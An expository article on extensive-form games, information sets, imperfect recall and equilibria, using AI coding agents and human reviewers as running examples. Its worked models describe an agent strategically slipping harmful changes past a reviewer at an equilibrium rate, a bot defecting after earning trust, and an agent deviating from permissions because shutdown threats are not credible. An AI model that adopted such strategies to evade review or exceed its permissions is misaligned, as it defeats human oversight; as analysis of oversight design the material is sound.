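# Extensive-Form Games and Information Sets as Models of Multi-Step AI Agent Decisions

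## What is an extensive-form game?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model that represents a sequence of decisions as a tree. Play begins at the root, each branch is a choice or a chance event, and each path ends with a payoff for every player. The model also specifies which points in the tree a player can tell apart when choosing. A poker player, unlike a chess player, does not know exactly where she is in the tree because she cannot see the other hands. The points she cannot tell apart form an information set.

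"Game" is a technical term here for any situation of this kind, including one in which a single decision-maker faces an uncertain environment and no opponent. The model is therefore a natural candidate for describing AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by running code, calling tools and sending messages. Most are now built on language models, and they usually act with only partial information.

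The theory grew out of a 1928 paper on parlour games by the mathematician John von Neumann, which he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern expanded into a book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The book already uses the word "strategy" for a complete set of instructions, one for each situation a participant could face, and it formally describes the course of play using sets. The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave the model its present form as a tree in a seven-page note, *Extensive Games* (1950), and then in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953), whose definition remains the standard one with small changes. Kuhn's main concern was information, and he claimed that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information", according to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021).

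### The approval game

For example, a coding agent has prepared a software change. The change is safe with probability 3/4 and harmful with probability 1/4, and the agent can see which. The agent can either submit the change to a human or drop it, in which case both get a payoff of 0. If the agent submits it, the human sees only that a submission has arrived, and she either approves it as it stands or reviews it.

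```
Chance
├─ safe (3/4) ──── Agent, set A1
│    ├─ drop ───── (0, 0)
│    └─ submit ─── Human, set H
│         ├─ approve ── (1, 1)
│         └─ review ─── (1, 0.6)
└─ harmful (1/4) ─ Agent, set A2
     ├─ drop ───── (0, 0)
     └─ submit ─── Human, set H
          ├─ approve ── (1, −4)
          └─ review ─── (−1, −0.4)
```

Each bracket holds the agent's payoff and then the human's. The numbers are illustrative. A review always lowers the human's payoff by 0.4, so a safe change gives her 1 without a review and 0.6 with one. A harmful change gives her −0.4 if she catches it in a review and −4 if she accepts it without one. The agent gets 1 whenever its change is accepted and −1 when a review exposes a harmful change.

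### The parts of the tree

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern definition of an extensive-form game, which has five components: a tree whose branches are labeled with actions, an assignment of each non-terminal node to a player or to chance, a fixed probability distribution at each chance node, a payoff for each player at each terminal node, and a division of each player's nodes into information sets.

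A node is a point in the tree that represents the whole history leading to it. The approval game has eleven nodes: one for chance, two for the agent, two for the human and six terminal nodes, where the game ends. Different histories always lead to different nodes, even if the world looks the same after both. A chess position that players can reach by two orders of moves appears twice in the tree. Likewise, a coding agent that can arrive at the same files by two routes is at a different node after each. The information sets specify whether the agent can tell those nodes apart.

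Actions are the branches that leave a player's node. For an AI agent, an action is typically a tool call or a message, and stopping also counts as one (this is what "drop" means). The definition doesn't specify how fine the steps should be. One could treat every word a language model produces as an action, but the tree would be enormous, and the tool call is the sensible unit for most questions about what an agent does to the world.

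A chance node belongs to no player, and its next branch comes from a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the players' strategies. For an AI agent, chance can represent which task arrives, a web page that fails to load, or a test that passes only some of the time. But if somebody plants instructions on a web page for agents to obey, and changes them when agents stop obeying, that person belongs in the tree as a player, because the page's contents depend on the agents' strategies and so are not a chance event.

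Payoffs appear only at the terminal nodes. They are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences over outcomes and over gambles among outcomes, and they include everything the player cares about. If a human reviewer cares what happens to her users, her payoff of −4 already reflects that. The scale is arbitrary for each player separately. Multiplying all the agent's payoffs by ten would change no decision, so a payoff of 1 for the agent can't be compared with a payoff of 1 for the human. Payoffs are the hardest component of the game to match to something in a real AI agent. A modeller can use the task score, the training reward, or a goal she suspects the system has, and these can differ.

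### Information sets

An information set is a set of decision nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. In the approval game, the agent has two information sets, A1 and A2, with one node in each, because it can see whether the change is safe. The human has one, H, which contains both of her nodes, so she knows she is at one of them but not which. She also knows the entire tree, including the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and all the payoffs, because the standard theory assumes that every player knows the structure of the game. This is a strong assumption about humans, and it may be no weaker for software.

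All nodes in one information set must offer the same actions, or the player could tell them apart. For example, if the human could approve, review or escalate a harmful change but only approve or review a safe one, she could tell from her options whether the change was harmful.

MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), a set of lecture notes, groups nodes into one information set when the player's observations do not distinguish them. For an agent built on a language model, this gives a fairly concrete test. Two histories lie in the same set if they produce exactly the same input to the model at that step, meaning its instructions, the conversation so far, the outputs of its tools and any notes it has saved and reloaded. The requirement that all nodes in a set offer the same actions is then mostly met automatically, because a different list of tools would be a different input.

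The test is less clear-cut when the input contains a clue that distinguishes the two nodes but the model misses it, such as one line in a very long log. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, allow for a similar case, in which a decision-maker may be unable to tell two points apart because it cannot draw the necessary inference from the evidence it has. The modeller must either put the two nodes in different sets and treat the failure as a mistake, or put them in one set and treat it as ignorance. This choice affects what counts as the agent's best strategy.

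Information sets also let a tree represent simultaneous moves, as *Representations of Games*, a section of an AI textbook, explains. Suppose two agents edit the same file at once. The modeller draws one agent as moving first and puts all the second agent's resulting nodes in one information set. Since the second agent cannot see the first agent's move, it doesn't matter which agent is drawn first.

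Kuhn also required that no single play of the game pass through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein drop this condition, as do Tewolde and colleagues. Without it, the model can also represent a player who returns to the same situation and cannot tell that they have been there before.

### Strategies and what they are worth

A player's pure strategy specifies one action for each of their information sets, including those that the strategy prevents from being reached. In the approval game, the agent has four pure strategies (two actions at A1 times two at A2) and the human has two. A strategy must specify the same action at every node in an information set, so the human has no strategy "approve the safe ones and review the harmful ones".

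Players can also randomise. With a mixed strategy, the player picks a pure strategy at random before play begins and follows it throughout. With a behavioural strategy, the player has a probability distribution over actions at each information set and makes a separate draw at every visit. A language model with fixed weights closely resembles a behavioural strategy, because each input yields probabilities over possible outputs and a fresh draw selects the output. The counterpart of a mixed strategy would be a collection of deterministic programs, one of which somebody picks at random and uses for the whole run.

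Take behavioural strategies for both players. Say the agent submits every safe change and submits a harmful one with probability 0.4, while the human approves with probability 0.75. The reach probability of a node is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. For the end point at which the human approves a harmful change this is

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.075.$$

The expected utility of a player is the sum, over all end points, of reach probability times payoff. If $\mu$ stands for the strategies of all the players, $z$ for an end point and $u_i(z)$ for the payoff of player $i$ there, then

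$$U_i(\mu) = \sum_z P(z \mid \mu)\, u_i(z).$$

The remaining reach probabilities are 0.5625 for a safe change approved, 0.1875 for a safe change reviewed, 0.15 for a harmful change dropped and 0.025 for a harmful change reviewed. (The agent never drops a safe change here, so that end point has probability 0.) The agent's expected utility comes to

$$0.5625 + 0.1875 + 0.075 - 0.025 = 0.8,$$

and the human's to

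$$0.5625 + 0.6 \times 0.1875 - 4 \times 0.075 - 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.365.$$

If we replace the numbers 0.4 and 0.75 with variables, both expressions become polynomials in the players' probabilities. Finding a good strategy for one player, with the others' strategies held fixed, therefore means maximising a polynomial, and the difficulty depends greatly on the information sets.

### From the tree to a payoff table

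Any finite tree turns into a table. List the pure strategies of each player, let every combination play out, and enter the expected utilities. For the approval game, with the agent's payoff first in each cell:

| Agent's strategy | Human approves | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Submit everything | 1, −0.25 | 0.5, 0.35 |
| Submit safe, drop harmful | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.45 |
| Drop safe, submit harmful | 0.25, −1 | −0.25, −0.1 |
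| Drop everything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For instance, the human's −0.25 in the top row is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−4). Game theorists call this table the normal form.

Converting the tree to a table loses information. The table averages over chance, so a reader who sees −0.25 cannot recover the 1 and the −4 behind it. The table also omits the order of events. Suppose the human instead set a policy for submissions in the morning, before any change existed, and the agent never learned what it was. That tree would yield exactly the same table, even though the human in it never has to decide with a submission in front of her. A more serious loss occurs in the bottom row, where the agent drops everything. The human's choice then makes no difference to anyone's payoff, so the table gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other. But she would still have to respond sensibly if a submission did arrive,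 and only the tree includes the point where she would make that decision.

The other problem with pure strategies is their number, which multiplies with every information set. An agent with a yes-or-no decision at each of thirty information sets has over a billion pure strategies. A behavioural strategy for the same agent can be described with thirty numbers, each giving the probability of choosing "yes" at one information set.

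### Not seeing and forgetting

The human in the approval game has imperfect information: she does not know whether the change is safe because she could not observe an earlier move by another player or by chance. She has not forgotten anything, so this differs from imperfect recall, in which a player loses information she once had. Both appear in the game tree as several nodes in one information set, and telling them apart requires looking back along the paths to those nodes to see whether the player ever had the information.

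A small alteration to the example produces imperfect recall. Suppose one session of the coding agent inspects the change and writes a summary, and a second session, which starts with an empty memory and sees only that a change exists, decides whether to submit. If the summary never reaches the second session, the agent's decision nodes after "safe" and after "harmful" lie in one information set, although the same player could tell the two cases apart a step earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein use a tree of this form, in which the decision-maker learns the outcome of a chance move and then forgets it, to illustrate the standard kind of imperfect recall. In two other kinds they describe, a player forgets its own earlier action or does not know whether it has already been at the current decision. They call the latter absentmindedness.

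The word "forgetting" can mislead here, because no memory has to fail. Piccione and Rubinstein draw on a 1957 paper by John Isbell to interpret a single player as an organisation whose members share one interest, act at different times and cannot pass on everything they know. A system that splits a task among several copies of one model fits that description closely. Designers also have reasons to make a single system forget. Tewolde and colleagues cite a driving assistant that must judge the driver's skill but, for privacy reasons, may not store information about the driver.

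When no player ever loses information in any of these ways, the game has perfect recall, and mixed and behavioural strategies are interchangeable by a theorem of Kuhn's. With imperfect recall they can differ sharply. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets her pick, and picks again just before the kick. She can score only if the two picks agree. With a mixed strategy, she can toss one coin before play to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", so her picks always agree. With a behavioural strategy, she has to randomise separately at each decision, and if she tosses a coin each time, her picks disagree half the time. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis of forgetful players because a coin toss whose result survives until the second decision is a kind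 of memory. A random number that an AI agent draws at the start of a run and can still read at the end is also a kind of memory.

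## How does an agent plan against an uncertain environment, and what does memory add?

When an agent has no opponent, every nonterminal node in the game tree belongs to either the agent or chance. The agent must find the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated before play begins. This is called the ex ante optimal strategy. If the agent remembers everything it learns, it can find this strategy by working back from the ends of the tree to the root.

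Suppose a coding agent has written a change that contains a bug with probability 0.3. Shipping the change has a payoff of 10 if it is clean and −20 if it is not, and holding it back has a payoff of 0. Before deciding, the agent can run a test that is always right but lowers the payoff by 1.

```
Agent, set D
├─ hold ──────────────────── 0
├─ ship ─ Chance
│    ├─ clean (0.7) ──────── 10
│    └─ bug (0.3) ────────── −20
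└─ test ─ Chance
     ├─ pass (0.7) ─ Agent, set P
     │    ├─ ship ─────────── 9
     │    └─ hold ─────────── −1
     └─ fail (0.3) ─ Agent, set F
          ├─ ship ─────────── −21
          └─ hold ─────────── −1
```

Before the agent acts, the code either contains the bug or doesn't, but the tree puts the chance move after the agent's first choice. The order makes no difference here because the agent cannot see the outcome when it makes that choice.

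### Backward induction

*Games in Extensive Form*, a set of lecture slides, describes backward induction as a loop. The agent starts with the decision nodes that lead only to end points, picks the best action at each, writes its payoff on the node, and treats the node as a new end point. It repeats this until only the root is left. At chance nodes, it uses the expected payoff instead of picking an action.

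At P, shipping yields 9 and holding yields −1, so P is worth 9. At F, holding is better, so F is worth −1. Testing is therefore worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6. Shipping untested is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and holding is worth 0. The best plan is to test and then ship only if the test passes. If testing lowered each payoff by k instead of 1, this plan would be worth 7 − k. That is at least the 1 from shipping untested when k is at most 6, so the agent should be willing to test for any k up to 6.

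If the test sometimes errs, an information set will contain more than one node. Suppose the test passes one buggy change in five. P then contains a clean node and a buggy node. Once the agent tests, it reaches the clean node with probability 0.7 and the buggy node with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After a pass, the change is clean with probability 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, and shipping is worth about 6.6. The whole plan is worth 4.8.

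The figure of 0.92 doesn't depend on how often the agent decides to test. Let $c(h)$ be the product of the chance probabilities on the path to a node $h$ in information set $I$, and $x(I)$ the product of the agent's own action probabilities. If the agent remembers its own past, $x(I)$ is the same for every node in $I$ and cancels:

$$P(h \mid I) = \frac{x(I)\,c(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} x(I)\,c(h')} = \frac{c(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} c(h')}.$$

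This lets backward induction work on information sets as well as single nodes. The agent can decide what to do at P before it decides how to get there.

If an agent never forgets, its best plan also stays best as the agent carries it out. Suppose the agent has followed that plan to some information set and finds a better way to continue. Every later decision it would change can be reached only through that set, so the change doesn't affect the rest of the plan. The revised plan would therefore have been worth more from the start, by the gain times the probability of reaching the set, which contradicts the assumption that the original plan was best.

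The argument applies only to the information sets that the plan reaches. If testing reduced the payoff by 8, the best plan would be to ship at once. Including an instruction to ship after a failed test would not lower that plan's expected payoff, because the agent would never test. Backward induction would still give the sensible instruction for a failed test.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a lone agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise. The average value of several actions can't exceed the value of the best one. Such an agent can also find its best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

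### Losing the test result

A language model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context, at each step, and the software that runs an agent often drops or condenses the oldest part. For example, the agent might read the test result, choose whether to write a short or long log entry, and then lose both the result and the entry when the software trims its context. The remaining context would still show that the agent ran a test.

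```
Agent, set D
├─ hold, ship ─ as before
└─ test ─ Chance
     ├─ pass (0.7) ─ Agent, set P
     │    ├─ short ─ Agent, set L ─ ship 9,   hold −1
     │    └─ long ── Agent, set L ─ ship 9,   hold −1
     └─ fail (0.3) ─ Agent, set F
          ├─ short ─ Agent, set L ─ ship −21, hold −1
          └─ long ── Agent, set L ─ ship −21, hold −1
```

The last four decision nodes now form one information set, L, so the agent must follow the same rule at all four. If the rule is to ship, testing is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−21) = 0. If the rule is to hold, testing is worth −1, and randomizing between the two gives a value in between. Testing is worth at most 0, so the best plan is to ship without testing, which is worth 1. The test is as accurate as before and the agent reads the result, but it forgets the result before deciding whether to ship.

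The log entry doesn't affect the payoffs, but the tree must include it to distinguish forgetting the result from never seeing it. Information sets exist only where a player moves, so if the agent saw the result and lost it before making any decision, the tree would look the same as if the agent had never seen it. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that not seeing and forgetting can be hard to distinguish for this reason. By adding dummy decisions, a modeller can turn any game with imperfect information into a strategically equivalent one whose only defect is imperfect recall.

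L must also hide which entry the agent wrote. Otherwise the agent could write a short entry after a pass and a long one after a fail, later infer the result from the length, and earn 6 again. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids by assumption. That assumption is hard to satisfy for a real coding agent, which can leave traces in files, commit messages and the code itself. In this example, one bit recording the result is enough to restore the full value of the test.

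### Perfect recall

The formal definition compares the player's own histories. Let $X_i(h)$ be the sequence of information sets that player $i$ has visited, and actions that player $i$ has taken, on the path to node $h$. Player $i$ has perfect recall if

$$X_i(h) = X_i(h') \quad \text{for all nodes } h, h' \text{ in the same information set of } i.$$

In the first tree, the condition holds trivially because each information set has one node. It still holds with the unreliable test, since the agent's own history at both nodes of P is "D, test". It fails in the second tree because the four nodes of L have four different histories, from "D, test, P, short" to "D, test, F, long". The human reviewer in the approval game has perfect recall because her history is empty at both of her nodes.

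In Kuhn's words, perfect recall means that the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices" (quoted in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*).

Ritzberger (1999), in *Recall in extensive form games*, showed that perfect recall has three independent components. The first is that players never forget what they did, which fails if an agent must repeat its first move and cannot recall it. The second is that players never forget what they knew, which fails for the agent whose test result was trimmed. The third is that a player's information sets have a consistent order in time, so that past, present and future have a clear meaning. This fails if an agent handles two tickets in a random order and, while working on either, does not know whether it has already done the other. Each ticket's information set then comes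 before the other's on some path. The third component also fails under absentmindedness, where a path passes through the same information set more than once.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add a test for perfect recall that is defined without reference to memory. They treat each choice as the set of end points still possible after it. Perfect recall holds exactly when, for any two overlapping choices of the same player, one contains the other. In the first tree, "test" contains "ship at P". In the second, "ship at L" and "short at P" share one end point, but each also has end points that the other lacks.

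They also argue that a tree without perfect recall doesn't properly capture rational behaviour, so theorists should assume perfect recall. This makes sense if forgetting is the player's own lapse. It is much less convincing when somebody else trims an agent's context, because the lost information is then a constraint on the agent, like the price of the test, and it's reasonable to ask what the best plan is under that constraint.

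### Kuhn's theorem

An agent using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan at random before play, while one using a behavioural strategy draws an action at random at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, in a game with perfect recall, every strategy of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives each end point the same probability. Sakos (2025) gives a full proof in *Lecture 13*.

To convert a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, we give each pure strategy a weight equal to the product of the probabilities that the behavioural strategy assigns to that pure strategy's actions at all the information sets. This works as long as no path visits the same information set twice.

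For the other direction, take an information set $I$ and consider only the pure strategies that allow play to reach it. The behavioural probability of action $a$ is the share of their weight that falls on strategies choosing $a$:

$$b(a \mid I) = \frac{\text{weight on strategies that allow } I \text{ and choose } a}{\text{weight on strategies that allow } I}.$$

(If no weight falls on strategies that allow $I$, any probabilities will do.) Under perfect recall, the strategies that allow the next information set on a path are exactly those that allow the previous set and choose the path's action there. When these fractions are multiplied along the path, each denominator therefore cancels the numerator before it. This leaves the total weight on strategies that make every move on the path, which is the probability of those moves under the mixed strategy.

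For example, suppose the agent in the first tree holds at once with probability 1/2, tests and follows the result with probability 1/4, and tests but holds regardless of the result with probability 1/4. The equivalent behavioural strategy tests with probability 1/2, ships at P with probability 1/2, and always holds at F. Under both strategies, the probability that the agent tests, sees a pass and ships is 0.175.

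The cancellation fails when an agent must match a first move it has forgotten, as in the penalty shoot-out. *Games in Extensive Form* uses the same tree without a goalkeeper. Every strategy allows play to reach the second decision, whatever the first move was, so the formula replaces the single coin toss between "left, left" and "right, right" with two separate tosses, and the moves no longer always match. No other probabilities fix this, because both matched paths can occur only if each move has positive probability at each decision, and then mismatches can occur too.

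An agent with no opponent loses nothing from this, because it can go left both times. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that without absentmindedness some pure strategy always does at least as well as any behavioural one. The failure of Kuhn's theorem matters when an opponent, such as the goalkeeper, gains from predicting the agent. The agent then needs to be unpredictable while keeping its choices consistent with each other, which it cannot do without memory.

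### Why designers make agents forget

Agents forget some things because their context is limited, but much of their forgetting is deliberate. One reason is privacy, as with the driving assistant. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives another example of this, a system that deletes what it learned about patients deemed unsuitable.

Running the same program in several places has a similar effect. Tewolde and colleagues describe a content recommender that runs on many phones which cannot contact one another during the day. The designers want to learn which content works, but they learn very little from a pure strategy because it shows every user the same thing, so here the system does need to randomise. This is a case of absentmindedness because the system as a whole passes through the same information set once per phone. The model also fits agents that developers test in simulation,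 if the deployed copy doesn't know what the tested copy did.

Forgetting can also save computation. Programs that solve very large games usually work on a smaller version, called an abstraction, that merges similar situations. Dropping unimportant details of the past leaves room to describe the present in more detail without making the abstraction larger. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that such abstractions were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em. The details are missing only from the abstraction, and the program still has access to the cards already played.

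### Forgetting as a commitment

The other reason to forget is that people may treat an agent differently if it has no memory of them. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study agents that can choose to forget and can prove that they did. They model this choice as an extra action in the game tree, taking an imaginary pill, which merges some of the agent's later information sets. The agent remembers taking the pill, and everyone else sees it do so.

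Their clearest example is a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at the same amount $v$ both times, where $v$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper with a memory will charge more on the second day if the customer bought on the first. The customer expects this and holds back. In equilibrium the first price is 0.3, and only customers with $v$ of at least 0.6 buy. They face a price of 0.6 the next day, and everyone else faces 0.3 again. (At $v$ = 0.6, buying on both days and waiting for the second day both leave the customer with 0.3.) Average revenue is

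$$0.4 \times (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45.$$

If the shopkeeper forgets the customer overnight, the customer has no reason to hold back from buying on the first day. The best price is 0.5 on both days, half of customers buy twice, and average revenue is 0.5 per customer. The shopkeeper would earn the same by promising never to use the purchase history if customers believed the promise, and forgetting makes it credible.

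Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after inspecting it. The sale can go ahead if the buyer can pay into escrow, inspect the information, and then either keep it or forget it and get a refund.

Schlegel and Sun argue that language models can do something human beings can't. Separate instances of a model can each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks, and end without passing anything on. Proving that no copy survives is difficult, and for this they rely on trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that let outsiders verify what code is running inside. They acknowledge that researchers have broken into such environments by observing timing and memory access.

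They also claim that conditional recall strictly dominates classical solutions, but they support this only with worked examples, one of which is evidence against the claim. When a gang extorts one business after another, a single owner who forgets the gang's record gains nothing, because the gang still punishes low offers to impress the next owner. The owners benefit only if they all forget together and the gang sees them do it.

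### What recall is worth

To measure what an agent loses by forgetting, Berker and colleagues start from the tree with imperfect recall and split each of the player's information sets according to the player's own history, so that nodes stay together only if the histories match. The result, $\mathcal{R}(\Gamma)$, is the coarsest version of the game $\Gamma$ in which the player has perfect recall. The value of recall is the ratio

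$$\mathrm{VoR}(\Gamma) = \frac{\text{player's utility in } \mathcal{R}(\Gamma)}{\text{player's utility in } \Gamma},$$

with the best plan, or some chosen kind of equilibrium, played in both.

Splitting the information sets restores what the player once knew and adds no other information. In one small example, a forgetful player can get 2/3, and restoring its memory raises this to 3/2. The player could get 2 if it also saw a hidden chance move, but that further gain is not due to recall.

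Utilities have no natural zero, so the ratio of the best plan's value with recall to its value without recall means little unless the modeller has a reason to put zero where it is. In the test example, these values are 6 and 1, a ratio of 6. Berker and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative, but some in this example are. Adding 21 to every payoff satisfies the assumption without changing any decision, and the ratio falls to 27/22, or about 1.23. The difference between the two values remains 5.

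Recall can matter to a lone agent that plays its best plan only if the tree has chance nodes or absentmindedness. Without either, the agent knows from its plan exactly where it will be at each step, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

When there are chance nodes but no absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most the number of end points still possible once the agent has fixed a plan. With perfect recall, the plan's value is the sum of probability times payoff over those end points. An agent without recall can always aim for the largest term in the sum, and no sum of $n$ terms exceeds $n$ times the largest. In the test example, this bound is 2. A sharper version uses the actual payoffs and gives 27/21.7, or about 1.24, which is very close to the true figure.

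Berker and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, using a game in which chance picks one of $n$ equally likely actions and the player must copy it twice. The player sees the action but forgets it after the first copy. Recall raises the player's success rate from $1/n$ to 1.

Absentmindedness can reduce the payoff much more. Suppose a player must choose left for the first half of $n$ rounds and right for the second half, but loses all memory between rounds. The best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. For ten rounds, recall multiplies the payoff by 1,024. When a tree has both chance nodes and absentmindedness, the two bounds multiply.

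### When more recall hurts

A lone agent that follows its best plan is never worse off with extra memory, because it can ignore what it remembers. With a second player, it can be worse off. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to try an investment bot. The bot first goes through a free trial and then handles her money, and it cooperates or defects at each stage. If it cooperates both times, it gets 2 and Alice gets 1. If it defects after the trial, it gets 3 and she gets 0. If it defects during the trial, or if she walks away at the start, it gets 0 and she is left with a small sum.

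Suppose the bot can't tell whether the trial is over. If it cooperates with probability $c$ each time, its expected payoff is $2c^2 + 3c(1-c) = 3c - c^2$, which is highest at $c = 1$, so it always cooperates and Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, it would cooperate in the trial and then take the money, so Alice would walk away and both would be worse off. As with the shopkeeper, memory does harm because someone else anticipates how the player will use it.

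Extra memory can also appear to hurt a lone agent if it settles for a stable plan, meaning one it can't improve by changing a single decision. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice. "Left, left" pays 1, "right, left" pays a tiny amount, and anything else pays 0. If the agent forgets its first move, only "left, left" is stable. If it remembers, a second plan is also stable: go right and then left, but if the first move was left, go right second. Going right after left gives up the payoff of 1, but the agent never reaches that decision, so changing it alone gains nothing. Changing only the first move to left would pay 0. Berker and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the notion of stability, which disappears when they require the plan to make sense at every decision the agent could have reached.

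Even this repair fails when memory is only partly restored. Suppose "left, left" scores 2, "right, right" scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. An agent that can't tell its first decision from its second must use one rule for both, and its only stable rule is left. If it learns which decision it is at but still forgets what it chose, "right, right" also becomes stable, because changing either move alone produces a mismatch. The longer version of the study, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), cites earlier work on two-player zero-sum games that similarly found that a finer abstraction can lead to worse equilibria.

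A designer who can give an agent only a little more memory must therefore choose carefully which information sets to split. Berker and colleagues prove that finding the best choice is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem is NP-hard even with a single agent and even if the designer could look up the best achievable payoff of any given tree without computing it.

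## What should an agent and a human do when each must anticipate the other?

An agent acting alone can look for its best strategy, but when a human also moves, each one's best strategy depends on the other's. In the approval game, reviewing is worthwhile for the human only if harmful changes arrive often enough, and submitting a harmful change is worth the risk for the agent only if reviews are rare enough. Game theorists therefore look for strategies that are good responses to each other.

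### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If $\mu_i$ is the strategy of player $i$ and $\mu_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, the condition is

$$U_i(\mu_i, \mu_{-i}) \ge U_i(\mu_i', \mu_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \mu_i'.$$

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. He matched each combination of strategies with the combinations that are best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination is a best response to itself.

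The proof does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Nash notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same expected payoffs, but in other games the payoffs can differ. The approval game is not zero-sum, because both sides gain when a safe change goes through.

### A threat nobody would carry out

Suppose a human has told an agent to stay within certain permissions. If the agent deviates, she can either shut it down and lose the work in progress or tolerate what it did. Each pair of payoffs again lists the agent's first and the human's second.

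```
Agent
├─ comply ──── (1, 2)
└─ deviate ─── Human
     ├─ shut down ── (0, 0)
     └─ tolerate ─── (2, 1)
```

The same game as a table:

| Agent's strategy | Human shuts down | Human tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Deviate | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

There are two equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the agent deviates and the human tolerates it. In the other, the agent complies because the human would shut it down. She can't improve on that plan, since a compliant agent never gives her the chance to use it. (She doesn't even have to threaten shutdown for certain. Any probability of at least 1/2 keeps the agent from gaining by deviating.)

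The equilibrium with a compliant agent relies on the human's threat to shut the agent down if it deviates. Once the agent has deviated, however, she has no reason to carry out the threat, because shutting it down gives her 0 and tolerating it gives her 1. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) describes non-credible threats as actions that a rational player would not take because they hurt the player who takes them.

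The economist Reinhard Selten excluded such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a node alone in its information set and contains everything after that node, with every information set either entirely inside or entirely outside it. Here the human's decision is a one-player subgame whose only equilibrium is to tolerate. The agent anticipates this and deviates, so "deviate, tolerate" is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Backward induction finds it in two steps.

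The table doesn't show the problem, just as the approval game's table didn't when the agent dropped everything. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten argues that the normal form is inadequate for this purpose because one can't detect subgame perfection in it.

In this model, the human can get the agent to comply by reducing her loss from a shutdown, but not by warning it more firmly that she will shut it down. If she keeps backups, so that her payoff from a shutdown is 1.5, she will prefer shutting the agent down to tolerating a deviation, and the agent will comply.

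### Solving the approval game

In the approval game, the agent gets 1 for submitting a safe change, whether the human approves or reviews it, and 0 for dropping it, so it always submits safe changes. The two remaining unknowns are the probability $s$ that the agent submits a harmful change and the probability $a$ that the human approves a submission.

A harmful change earns the agent 1 if she approves it and −1 if she reviews it, so submitting it is worth

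$$a \cdot 1 + (1-a)(-1) = 2a - 1,$$

against 0 for dropping it. The agent submits if $a$ is above 1/2, drops if $a$ is below 1/2, and is indifferent at exactly 1/2.

The human's choice depends on the probability $q$ that a submission is harmful. By Bayes' rule,

$$q = \frac{\tfrac14 s}{\tfrac34 + \tfrac14 s} = \frac{s}{3+s}.$$

Approving is worth $(1-q) - 4q = 1 - 5q$ to her, and reviewing is worth $0.6(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.6 - q$. The two are equal at $q = 1/10$. She reviews if the risk $q$ is higher and approves if it is lower.

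She must approve exactly half the time, so $a = 1/2$. If she approved more often, the agent would submit every harmful change, $q$ would rise to 1/4, and she should review everything instead. If she approved less often, the agent would drop every harmful change, $q$ would fall to 0, and she should approve everything instead. She is willing to randomize only if $q = 1/10$, and solving $s/(3+s) = 1/10$ gives $s = 1/3$.

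This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A submission arrives with probability 3/4 + 1/12 = 5/6, and each is worth 1 − 5 × 1/10 = 1/2 to the human, so her value is 5/12, or about 0.417. The agent's value is 3/4, which comes entirely from safe changes.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the agent loses 3 instead of 1 when a harmful change is caught, it still submits a third of harmful changes, but the human reviews only a quarter of submissions instead of half. Her value remains 5/12. She does benefit if a review lowers her payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.4. She is then indifferent at $q$ = 0.05, the agent submits only about 16% of harmful changes, and her value rises to about 0.59.

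### Beliefs at points that play never reaches

Subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium in the approval game because the only subgame is the whole game. The part of the tree that follows A1 contains only one of the two nodes in H, so it splits an information set and is not a subgame. The same is true of the part that follows A2.

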